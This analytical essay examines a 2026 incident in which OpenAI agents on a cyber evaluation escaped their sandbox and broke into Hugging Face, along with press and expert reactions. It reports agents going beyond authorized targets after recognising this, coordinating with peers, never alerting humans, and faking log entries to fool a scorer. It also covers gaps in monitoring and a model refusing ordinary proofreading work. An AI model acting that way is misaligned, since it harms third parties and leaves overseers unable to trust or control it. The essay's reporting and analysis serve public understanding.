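The signs in May were the best chance to prevent all this. About six weeks before the break-in, somebody at OpenAI had seen both unauthorized messages and unauthorized internet access, the main elements of what followed. That information didn't reach the people who needed it in July. In its public account, OpenAI says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but its technical report, published the same day, uses "could have" in the passage that Forlini quotes. "Should have" is the better description, at least for what the team saw in May.

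OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the agents' behavior as it happened. Its models reason in text before they act, and some of the monitors read this text. The monitors covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they were not running on the tests in this incident.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour, so they should be good at detecting the same break-in. However, several agents wrote plainly that they were attacking another company, which any competent monitor should catch.

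The customer-facing safeguards might have helped too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the systems around it during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. A person using ChatGPT at home is therefore much less likely to cause a similar incident than a researcher running a test with the safeguards off. But laboratories will keep running such tests, and a hundredth of the original rate may still be too high for a company that runs thousands of agents.

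### From security problem to misalignment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" because of how deeply the agents had got into Hugging Face's platform. By September, OpenAI had come to think that the cause was models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

This affects what people look for. A security team wants to know which barrier failed and how to repair it. Someone worried about misalignment would also ask what else the models did when they were stuck, including actions that didn't breach any barrier. OpenAI found a fair amount of such behavior when it searched its training and testing records. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that the company had notified dozens of third parties by late September.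 In some cases, models got past access controls. Others were what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post information on other people's websites and somebody has to clean it up.

The company also said that agents in its research environment had sent out training and evaluation data while using outside services, and it had to remove users' images from hosting sites. In August it had said that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data. The September disclosure does not contradict this because it covers a wider range of activity. The review was ongoing, but the Hugging Face break-in remained the most severe case OpenAI had found.

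OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* (2026) notes that other AI companies later reported concerning events of their own.

The legal consequences are still unsettled. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet after a student released it as an experiment in 1988. The student was convicted, but intent would probably be harder to prove against OpenAI, because he released the worm himself, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack anyone.

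Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, according to CyberScoop. In early October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, revealed that he had also subpoenaed the company. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes his subpoena as part of a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models.

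## How did the press connect the remark with the incident?

The interview came out on a Saturday, and most of the coverage followed on Monday 27 and Tuesday 28 July. By then OpenAI had admitted its part in the break-in, and many reporters linked the two stories, often with the word "after", which leaves readers to decide what the connection is. The connection may only be that the two things happened close together. It may be irony, because Altman was praising the future while his company was explaining how its models had broken into another company. Or the break-in may be evidence that he is right.

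### "Days after" and "two weeks after"

Zahn's report for ABC News ran under the line "Altman spoke days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own." James (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, a report for the computer hardware site Tom's Hardware, put the remark "two weeks after" the hack. Both can be right, because there are several events to count from:

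| Event | Date | Days before the episode came out |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' campaign against outside systems begins | 9 July | 16 |
| The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 14 |
| Hugging Face shuts them out | 13 July | 12 |
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 16 July | 9 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to it | 20 July | 5 |
| OpenAI discloses its part | 21 July | 4 |

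James's figure is exact if the hack began when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. In the body of his report, Zahn counted from OpenAI's disclosure, writing that the remarks came "days after OpenAI revealed" the attack, which is a reasonable description of a four-day gap. The line above the story, probably to save words, applied the same phrase to the hack itself, which had been over for twelve days. ABC's San Francisco station ran Zahn's story the next day with the same line.

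Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune on 27 July that the agent had broken out of its sandbox "last week", and Antipov (2026) gave the same date in *Сэм Альтман продаёт сингулярность рынку прямо перед выходом OpenAI на биржу*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab. Only the disclosure had come the previous week. Hugging Face had said on 16 July that the intruder spent a weekend in its systems, so the break-in must have been at least two weeks old by 27 July. The University of Sydney (2026) correctly wrote on 31 July that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in "days earlier".

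The difference is small, but someone who reads that Altman announced the singularity a few days after an AI hacked a company will naturally assume that he was reacting to the hack. The shorter count also leaves out the week that OpenAI took to realize that the agents were its own.

### A crowded week

Many outlets left the hack out of their headlines. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity* used his line "This is the moment" instead, and Jucan, who credits Business Insider, did much the same in Romanian. *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* (Mullick, 2026), a report for the American Bazaar, mentioned the hack only well down the page, as an example of why people worry about giving AI agents too much independence. Mullick wrote, accurately but vaguely, that OpenAI had "recently disclosed" it.

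Other outlets connected the remark with different news. The summary of ABC News' short video *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026) is about Altman's plan to show OpenAI's newest model to the Trump administration. *Welcome to July 26, 2026* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter The Innermost Loop, gives Anthropic's release of a new model, Claude Opus 5, as the "case in point" for the remark.

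Reporters could have paired the remark with any of several striking events that weekend. There was so much AI news in July that almost anything Altman said would have come within days of something remarkable, so the timing alone means very little.

Still, the press had some basis for the connection, because some people were already using the word "singularity" about the Hugging Face incident when Altman's remark came out. On 22 July, three days before the episode came out, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 22, 2026* (2026) opened with the line "The Singularity just filed its first incident report." This is weak evidence by itself, since the newsletter opens with the singularity on other days too. But a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), also mentions that the incident had set off a heated discussion of the singularity the week before.

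The connection may go back to a single American reporter, though it appeared in Chinese and Russian within a day or two. IT之家's story opens with nearly the same sentence as Business Insider's, about a moment in the AI race that belongs in science fiction. IT之家 and Antipov then cover many of the same topics: the lunch-table conversations, the hack, Altman's forecast that AI will surpass people by 2030, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and Demis Hassabis's prediction of a change a hundred times greater than the industrial revolution. Both were most likely working from Business Insider's story, as Jucan was.

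Some reports changed the remark slightly. Altman's "like" is probably just a filler word, but IT之家 translated it as "more or less" and Jucan as "practically", which made him sound more cautious to readers in China and Romania. Antipov left the word out, so in his version Altman says flatly that we are already inside the singularity.

### Irony and the recording date

Antipov made the irony sharper than anyone else in the line under his headline, where Altman celebrates the future while the neural network breaks through Hugging Face's defences. The headline itself is about Altman selling the singularity to the market just before OpenAI goes public.

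That would be literally true only if Altman gave the interview between 9 and 13 July. He may have, but neither Morse's listing for the episode nor the news reports give a recording date. Quiroz-Gutierrez first wrote, correctly, that the interview came out over the weekend, but a few paragraphs later he had Altman speaking "over the weekend". ABC made the same assumption when it wrote "spoke days after". Podcast hosts often hold a recording for days or weeks before releasing it, so a release date does not show what the guest knew when he spoke.

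If Altman spoke with Morse before 16 July, he could not have read about the break-in. Between 16 and 19 July he could have heard of it, but only as an attack by someone else. He could have called the singularity "hugely positive" while knowing what his company's models had done to Hugging Face only if they spoke in the period of about five days that began on 20 July.

It is also unclear whether Altman mentions the incident anywhere in the 70 minutes. He probably doesn't discuss it at length, because the reporters who mentioned the hack alongside the remark had good reason to quote him on it, and none of them did. Zahn used the company's written statement for OpenAI's side.

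There is a small hint that Morse and Altman recorded the interview before the news broke, but it is too weak to settle the date. Morse had interviewed Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, on the same podcast in December 2025, so he would surely have wanted to ask Altman about the break-in at Delangue's company if he knew that OpenAI's models were behind it. But he may have agreed not to ask, or wanted to stick to the subject in the episode's title, how to start a startup.

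Some of the irony remains no matter when Altman made the remark, because people heard him call the singularity "awesome for the world" in the same week that they learned what his company's models had done. But whether he was callous or tone-deaf depends on what he knew when he said it. After 21 July, Altman could presumably have asked Morse to delay the episode, so he may bear some blame for the timing, but that is a much smaller complaint.

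### The hack as evidence

Charles (2026), a story for the website BroBible, is headlined "Sam Altman Says AI Entered Singularity After OpenAI's Technology Carried Out An Autonomous Cyber ...". The headline is ambiguous, perhaps unintentionally. It could mean that Altman spoke after the attack, or that he said AI entered the singularity after the attack, perhaps because of it. He doesn't make the second claim in any of the quotations in the coverage.

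Altman also said that "we" are in the singularity, but Charles, James and Mullick all had headlines in which AI entered it. This wording makes the hack sound more relevant to his remark, because it makes AI the subject of both stories.

The descriptions of the hack are fair, but they also push readers in different directions. "Autonomous Cyber Attack" and ABC's "on its own" make the models sound independent, which makes Altman's claim seem more plausible. Tom's Hardware's headline for James's report describes the models as cheating on a benchmark, and the summary below it describes them using large amounts of computing power to steal answers, which sounds much less like the start of a new era.

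Antipov wrote in his article that one sign of the new era was the arrival of systems that can carry out complex chains of actions by themselves, and he gave the break-in as an example. This sentence comes right after a paraphrase of Altman, so a reader could easily think the example was Altman's.

Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in Fortune could lead readers to the same mistake. After quoting the remark, he wrote of Altman that it was "easy to see why he might have a point", and immediately turned to the hack. Yet the headline was about an expert who thinks the breach "doesn't prove it". The expert, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, said the agents had not set their own goals. The article quotes nothing from the podcast about Hugging Face, so the argument that the hack supports Altman's claim seems to be Fortune's.

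TechNews' *Hugging Face 遭駭事件後奧特曼再稱已進入「奇點」，但遭反駁只是忘了幫 AI 設圍欄* (2026), a Taiwanese story evidently based on Fortune's, went further. According to its headline, Altman claimed "again" after the Hugging Face hack that we have entered the singularity, and was told that people just forgot to put a fence around the AI. The word "again" is useful because Altman had been writing similar things since 2025. The part about the fence is less fair, because Jackson doesn't mention one in Fortune's quotations and OpenAI did build one, the sandbox, though it failed.

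Headlines like these can also make Altman's claim look weaker than it is. Someone can accept that the hack proves nothing about the singularity and still agree with Altman for other reasons, such as AI's growing role in AI research. A reader who sees only the headline may think Jackson has refuted Altman, but none of these outlets quotes Altman making the argument that Jackson answered.

### Musk's reply

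Elon Musk himself connected the incident with the singularity, though only loosely. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in response to a post listing recent AI advances, including the Hugging Face incident. Fortune describes this as joining the debate, but Musk was replying to the post, not to Altman, and he didn't single out the incident. He counted the advances as a whole as signs of the singularity, but might not have said the same about the break-in alone.

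The break-in can't have changed Musk's mind, because he had held this view for at least six months. At the end of January, people were excited about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one bot complained about its human and another claimed to have a sister. Fortune (2026) reported that Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, posted "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied, "Yeah." The next day Musk called it "just the very early stages of the singularity". If Moltbook was enough to convince him, his agreement in July adds very little to the case that the hack was special.

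Musk repeated the claim at the end of July and gave a different reason. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 1, 2026* (2026) quotes him as writing, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the singularity." His argument is based on AI's abilities and does not depend on whether the agents escaped their sandbox.

By then, some of the press had stopped mentioning the hack. A 凤凰网 story on 1 August, with a headline about Altman and Musk reaching a consensus, did not mention Hugging Face. It also reported Altman as saying that AI could already automate 30 to 40 per cent of the work people do. Five days earlier, IT之家 had reported the same figure as a forecast of what AI might eventually automate.

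## Why did some commentators call it hype?

When sceptics wrote "hype" or "PR" that summer, some meant Altman's remark, which they took for salesmanship, and others meant OpenAI's announcement of the break-in. It is easy to agree with one criticism and not the other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the singularity talk was laughable but that the break-in should worry everybody.

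### Marcus and the missing definition

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus calls the coverage of Altman "CEO said a thing" journalism, in which reporters treat an executive's opinion as an event. He writes that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job. He doesn't see why Altman's claim was news, since Musk had been saying the same for years and Altman had already said it himself in *The Gentle Singularity*.

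Marcus mainly complains that, as far as he knows, none of these executives has defined what they mean, and nobody but him has asked. He calls Altman's essay self-contradictory and says it "never defines the term". He is right that the term is undefined, since the essay sets no threshold.

Marcus therefore tried several definitions himself and found that none had come about: an age of abundance, a loss of human control (people can still switch AI off, he writes), Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, a future nobody can see into, and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He tested Good's version with ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. An AI as good as the best people ought to manage all ten, but by his count, AI could do at most two. He made that count around the time of the remark, and AI has improved quickly since, so it is a poor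 guide to what AI can do now.

He also pointed to what he calls the "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and later quietly hire people again. This is a good reason to distrust companies' claims about replacing workers, but it is weaker evidence against the singularity as Altman describes it, which has only just started and still feels ordinary.

The missing definition does not by itself show that the remark was promotion. An undefined claim suits a salesman because nobody can prove it false, but people with nothing to sell have been just as vague. Von Neumann's singularity, as Ulam recalled it, had no threshold either. Marcus agreed with an entrepreneur who had dismissed all the recent singularity talk on X as nothing more than PR, but his evidence about motive is mostly that chief executives tend to talk like this. That is true, but some of them also mean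 what they say, and founders often have to believe in something before they can sell it. Altman had been saying much the same for over a year.

Marcus objected less to Hassabis, another executive with products to sell, because his claim was more modest. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" was "safer".

### The stock-market listing

Antipov suggested a more specific motive. OpenAI was reportedly preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, which Antipov wrote could happen before the end of 2026. He concluded that Altman's words therefore looked like both a judgement about technology and an attempt to convince investors. This is milder than his headline, which mentions only that Altman was selling the singularity to the market.

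*OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a possible listing in June. But the plan had apparently changed by the time of Altman's remark. Techzine had already relayed a New York Times report, based on three people familiar with the decision, that OpenAI would not go public until 2027. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly told employees the same. One option the company's advisers had offered was to wait until 2027 and keep its target valuation of a trillion dollars. The listing was therefore probably at least five months away when Antipov wrote that Altman was selling the singularity "right before" it.

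Altman confirmed the delay on 11 September, when he told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, "I would say not 2026." He said "given everything happening with safety", this would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic that week with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and calls to slow down had followed.

Safety concerns were a flattering reason to delay the IPO, though they may have been sincere. If the New York Times is right, OpenAI had settled on 2027 more than two months before Coxon resigned, and its advisers had been talking about the share price. Estrada's description of safety concerns as "contributing" to the decision seems about right. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the fears "deeply valid" but wondered whether it is easier to talk about an apocalyptic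 future than about present concerns.

OpenAI had still not gone public by early November, when Brockman said at a conference that it would be ready to do so in 2027. According to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026), it was then trying to raise about $30 billion privately and wanted to finish before Anthropic went public. The deal could value OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion.

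The delay weakens Antipov's theory but doesn't rule it out. Altman was not about to sell shares to the public in July, but OpenAI needs so much money that he always has investors to impress. Garfinkle says investors have given the company more than $180 billion. But that motive would explain a remark about the singularity in any month of the past few years, so it doesn't show that he made this one for investors. He had also published *The Gentle Singularity* a year before OpenAI filed for the listing.

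### Did OpenAI stage the break-in?

Some people thought OpenAI had staged or invented the break-in. Others accepted that it was real but thought OpenAI had described it in a way that flattered its models. Evidence that the break-in happened refutes only the first accusation.

The technology blogger Martin Alderson wrote in *The first known runaway AI agent* that, from the commentary he had read, most people seemed to believe the incident was a marketing stunt. A Bluesky user told the journalist Casey Newton, "This is basically a marketing pitch for their models," in an exchange Newton quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The user found it suspicious that a company dependent on investment turned out to have a secret, very powerful model, and that anonymous insiders were available to confirm how good it was.

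Moritz Grumbach (2026) only hinted at deception. In a guest column for a German start-up site, he wrote that Genghis Khan had his horsemen tie branches to their horses' tails so the dust would make his army look larger. Since the army was real, the comparison fits exaggeration better than fraud.

Alderson considered the stunt theory and rejected it, mainly because of the order of events. Hugging Face published its disclosure five days before OpenAI came forward, and did not name OpenAI. The company also reported bringing in outside forensic specialists, and it apologized to users for the disruption. On 20 July, Axios described the break-in as apparently among the first known cyberattacks led by an AI agent. The most dramatic description of the event was therefore circulating before OpenAI had commented, and it came from the victim, which didn't know whose product it was describing.

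Alderson also considered whether the aim was to make freely downloadable models look unsafe, since they compete with OpenAI's. In that case, it would be strange for Hugging Face to announce that it had needed one to investigate the attack.

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, which makes it harder to argue that the two companies agreed on the five-day gap to make the story convincing. In *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), the German blogger Marcel Weiß (2026) approvingly quotes a post by the commentator JD Pressman. Pressman argues that anyone who calls the incident a stunt is accusing Hugging Face of lying to the police, unless they think OpenAI expected to profit from giving Hugging Face grounds for a criminal case against OpenAI.

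Hugging Face's disclosure does not rule out Pressman's alternative. If OpenAI had deliberately attacked an unsuspecting company for publicity, Hugging Face would have written the same thing on 16 July. The later findings make this very hard to believe, because they describe failures that a company would be unlikely to stage to show off its models. After Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI's staff took a week to work out whose they were, and in the meantime the agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

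Pixel Envy's blog post *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* (2026) sensibly argues that scepticism is good but "a good skeptic follows the evidence", and that Hugging Face seems to have provided plenty in its post-mortem. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. OpenAI had engaged CrowdStrike, so this support is not fully independent, but METR and Redwood Research published their own conclusions. The staging theory is almost certainly false, since a hoax would by now need at least five organizations to stay silent.

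Alderson also argued that technologists who dismiss a real attack as a stunt will be badly prepared for the next one. He thought attacks like this were clearly feasible, whether or not this one was genuine. His argument is not evidence about what happened in July, but it is a good reason to check such claims before dismissing them.

### Can a crime be good advertising?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought the stunt theory was absurd. In another post that Weiß quotes, Miles wrote that no company would market a product by announcing that it sometimes "goes out of control and commits multiple felonies", and that some people will believe almost anything if it sounds cynical enough. Weiß could hardly believe that anybody had to say something so obvious. Alderson doubted that a publicist could write a worse headline than "dangerous AI escapes lab".

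Altman himself had said, though, that fear can sell things. In April, he used the phrase "fear-based marketing" while talking about Anthropic's Mythos model on the podcast Core Memory. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes him as calling it "clearly incredible marketing" to tell people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them, and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. Three months later, critics accused OpenAI of using fear in much the same way.

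Anthropic looked both powerful and careful because it had announced a dangerous model and withheld it. OpenAI had to announce that it had failed to contain its models, unlike the bomb-maker in Altman's analogy, who still controls the bomb. Some customers may well be impressed by a model that can break into Hugging Face, but a bank or hospital considering running OpenAI's agents on its own systems would also want to know whether they would stay within the limits set for them. So Miles is right that nobody would choose this as an advertisement, even if a company might try to use it as one afterwards.

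The affair also cost OpenAI money, though less than the headline figure of 3 million GPU hours might suggest. (A GPU hour is one hour of work by one of the chips that run AI models.) *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had spent those hours on its investigation by early August, using its own models to read through more than 7 billion logs. Three experts told Forlini that this much computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and she thought $7 million a safe guess.

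If the break-in had been a publicity stunt, $7 million would have been cheap. That is roughly the cost of a thirty-second Super Bowl advertisement, and about 0.02 per cent of the $30 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise in November. Forlini points out that OpenAI may not have spent anything extra, because it could have taken the computing time from its existing research budget.

OpenAI would also have lost research time. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at the company, said at the Black Hat conference in August that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". For a company competing with Anthropic and Google, a few lost weeks could easily matter more than the price of the chips. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that no company would invent an incident that forced it to pause training,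 as Altman had said OpenAI did after this one. Alexander promised to "eat crow" if it later emerged that OpenAI had needed to rearrange its computers anyway.

Forlini also expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect its share price when the company goes public, because investors would ask whether they could trust it. This makes the two popular theories hard to reconcile, because if Altman was trying to win over investors before a listing, he had good reason to keep his models out of other companies' servers.

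The break-in does not seem to have deterred investors. The valuation under discussion in November was at least 40 per cent above the trillion dollars that OpenAI had been aiming for in June. OpenAI's sales to businesses had been growing quickly in the meantime, so the higher valuation doesn't show that the break-in helped, but it does suggest that the damage was smaller than one might have guessed in August.

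### "Partner"

The better-informed critics objected to how OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, though they did not think the company had staged anything. The headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", did not disclose that OpenAI's models had caused the incident. Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Altman thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this" when he linked to the announcement.

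Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". By her account, Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to break into its systems, then found out it was OpenAI. She would have expected somebody to go to prison, but the press was talking about "rogue" models and what they could do rather than what OpenAI had done.

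The security expert Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed a crime like this, lawyers would have drafted his press release, not his marketing team. He told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought the real story was that OpenAI had recklessly reduced the models' safeguards, run them in a poor sandbox and watched them too loosely to stop them in time. Most of this held up, and a month later OpenAI admitted that its monitors had not been running on these tests.

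"Hype" is an odd word for Gebru and Hutchins's complaint, because hype means exaggeration and Gebru thought OpenAI had made a serious offence sound smaller than it was. The two charges are consistent only if the models are considered separately from the company. OpenAI could play up its models' capabilities and play down its own part in what they did in the same announcement.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, asked people to imagine a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. "We would not marvel at the engineering of the new chemical," he said. People would demand to know what had gone wrong and how the company would prevent a worse spill.

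Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, made a similar point about the phrase "going rogue". He thought it moved the blame from the experimenters to the model. It also makes the model sound almost alive, which he thought AI companies like. OpenAI had not used the phrase in its announcement, so reporters are partly responsible for it. Klingebiel made this point too, saying the story works "because journalists are on deadline".

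Some of the announcement does read like promotion. OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and said it wanted to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of". The announcement included a chart from the UK's AI Security Institute comparing how well models carry out long cyberattacks. It also encouraged security teams to apply for OpenAI's trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. That comes uncomfortably close to Altman's bomb shelter. But defenders did need such access, since commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack log.

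OpenAI's description of the unnamed second model as "pre-release" also had promotional value, because the word normally means that a release is coming. Alderson concluded that the model was "almost certainly GPT6", and Alexander made the same guess. Alexander apologized for his mistake a week later, when OpenAI explained that the model was only a research prototype. OpenAI may have chosen the word carelessly, but for a week well-informed people believed that its next product had broken into Hugging Face.

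The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, in a comment that Willison (2026) posted on his blog, said he believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have carried out this sort of break-in with the right software around it. He said it was surprising "because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". Alderson also thought the escape owed more to a barrier that people had trusted too much than to a breakthrough in AI. If they are right, OpenAI presented a failure of its sandbox as evidence of its model's ability. However, Ptacek was stating a belief rather than reporting a test, and getting into Hugging Face took much more than getting out of the sandbox.

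In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus cites a software engineer who thought the announcement read like marketing, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic both love "playing the doom card". He writes that OpenAI made an alarming result more likely by switching off its usual safeguards to show how bad things could get. He still thinks the break-in should be a wake-up call, and he expects more like it.

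Hugging Face had something to promote as well. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, found the spin "a little too clean" because both companies came out looking great. In the announcement, Delangue said the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openly shared models, as Alexander points out. Delangue later shared posts that described the Chinese model's "heroic stand" against the intruder, although the model had only analysed the logs. Alexander, in turn, slightly overstates the agents' success when he writes that they got everything they wanted and then left, because Hugging Face did shut them out.

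The partnership was also less friendly than the headline suggested, since Delangue was publicly making demands of OpenAI within four days. He wrote that the attack "deserves an unprecedented response," according to ITPro.

Newton called the staging theory "ridiculous" and compared its believers to people who think climate scientists are in it for the money. He conceded that the charge of flattery was "slightly stronger", but doubted that any benefit to OpenAI could outweigh the risk of a model that can't be controlled and might attack other companies.

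Newton's reply gives a good reason for OpenAI not to want a break-in. But by 21 July the break-in had already happened, and OpenAI could only choose how to describe it. A flattering description carried little further risk, so the reply does not really answer Gebru or Hutchins.

Newton's larger complaint was that phrases like "it's just marketing" are "invitations to stop thinking about AI". That is true of the staging theory, which lets people ignore the whole affair, but Hutchins wanted people to think harder about it and to look first at OpenAI's management. Pixel Envy found it odd that Newton had built his column around a handful of pseudonymous Bluesky users, none of them experts, and had some sympathy for people who no longer believe anything the AI industry tells them. Newton also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which benefits when people take the dangers of AI seriously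 and perhaps also when OpenAI looks careless. Readers may want to bear this in mind, though it doesn't weaken his argument against the staging theory.

OpenAI's later publications look much less like advertising. In its update of 28 July, the seven bullet points that Forlini contrasted with Hugging Face's long report, the company admitted to further intrusions. After the Black Hat talk, many people praised it for its candour. The August report included the missed warnings from May, the sort of detail that Hutchins's lawyers would have fought to leave out.

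## Why did others call it a warning?

People who called the break-in a warning may have disliked how OpenAI announced it, but they cared more about what the agents had done. They argue that OpenAI gave its models a narrow task, and some of the agents continued even after recognizing that they were probably doing something unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI stopped them for days. If that can happen during a routine test, the argument goes, a company can't rely on its models to avoid unauthorized actions or on its staff to notice them.

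### What the agents knew

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, which tests new AI models for cybersecurity risks. On the day Altman's interview came out, he said in AFP's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) that the models "understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out" but "did it anyway". He took this as a sign that "we don't know how to reliably control these models".

Ladish's claim went beyond the evidence available at the time. OpenAI had described what the models did and what they were trying to achieve, but had published nothing about whether the models knew their actions were forbidden. The investigation that Wijk and colleagues published a month later mostly supports him.

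The task was narrow. According to the investigators, each agent was told to attack a given program through one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to attack that way. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra".

To see whether such remarks were typical, the investigators checked between 10 and 30 of about 1,300 transcripts, a small sample. In those, agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended, and none had concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of the task. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attacking agents, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. If it did, the agents' behavior was probably worse than reported, because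 the investigators suspected that its summaries were too favorable to the agents.

Agents rarely stopped even when they recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Most of the agents on the message board that never joined the attack were not active at its height. Of the 533 that were active then, more than 90 per cent joined.

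None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. One decided that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. This may be the most worrying finding, because a single alert might have ended the break-in.

### Why nobody stopped them

Some people at OpenAI had already seen what the agents were doing. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June, twelve days before the campaign against outside systems began. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The leaders of the July response still didn't know about the board.

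The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff failed for weeks to notice the agents colluding. Their decision to let the test continue after they noticed is harder to excuse than the initial failure.

The attack also ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, since they don't seem to have used up their allotted computing. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

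In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), two journalists at Transformer conclude that everyone responsible for advanced AI, from Congress to the companies, is "completely unprepared" even for what already exists. One company's lapses are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the first proposals from Washington do suggest that politicians had misunderstood the problem. On 23 July two members of Congress unveiled a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a kill switch. OpenAI could already switch its agents off, and did so soon after an alert finally led it to check on them. Until then, nobody with the authority to stop the agents understood that there was a reason to.

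### Cheating and scheming

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, thought the incident fell well short of what worries safety researchers most. The model found an unexpected way to reach its goal but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal", he said in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report. He saw no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-founded the safety non-profit LawZero, was more worried and told Nolan that recent models are more inclined than earlier ones "to cheat, lie, and scheme to achieve a goal".

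Ó hÉigeartaigh still looks mostly right after the August findings. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer and hardly ever seemed to think about deceiving people.

That is only partly reassuring, since people rely on the same records. Ladish expects models to become harder to control because they will get "better at hiding their behavior". These agents had begun learning to hide theirs, though not from people.

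### Willison's laptop

In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes the defining trait of the newest models as "relentless proactivity". A month earlier, he had noticed Claude Fable starting web servers on his laptop just to help him fix how a web page displayed. That habit is useful on a laptop, or at worst a quirk, but it is dangerous in a model that can break into computers and has no filters. Willison expects such a model to find a route to its goal if people leave one open, "even inadvertently".

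He was not surprised by the skill involved. In ExploitGym's first results, published in May, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898 problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. ExploitGym had already concluded that AI agents' ability to attack real software was "no longer a hypothetical capability".

Willison was angriest about the commercial safeguards that had blocked the defenders. Claude Fable 5 refused to proofread his post about the incident. He thought rules meant to make people safer might be doing the opposite. Readers who agreed that the incident was a warning could still disagree about the response, with some persuaded to loosen safeguards for defenders and others to slow down AI development.

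### The views Alexander collected

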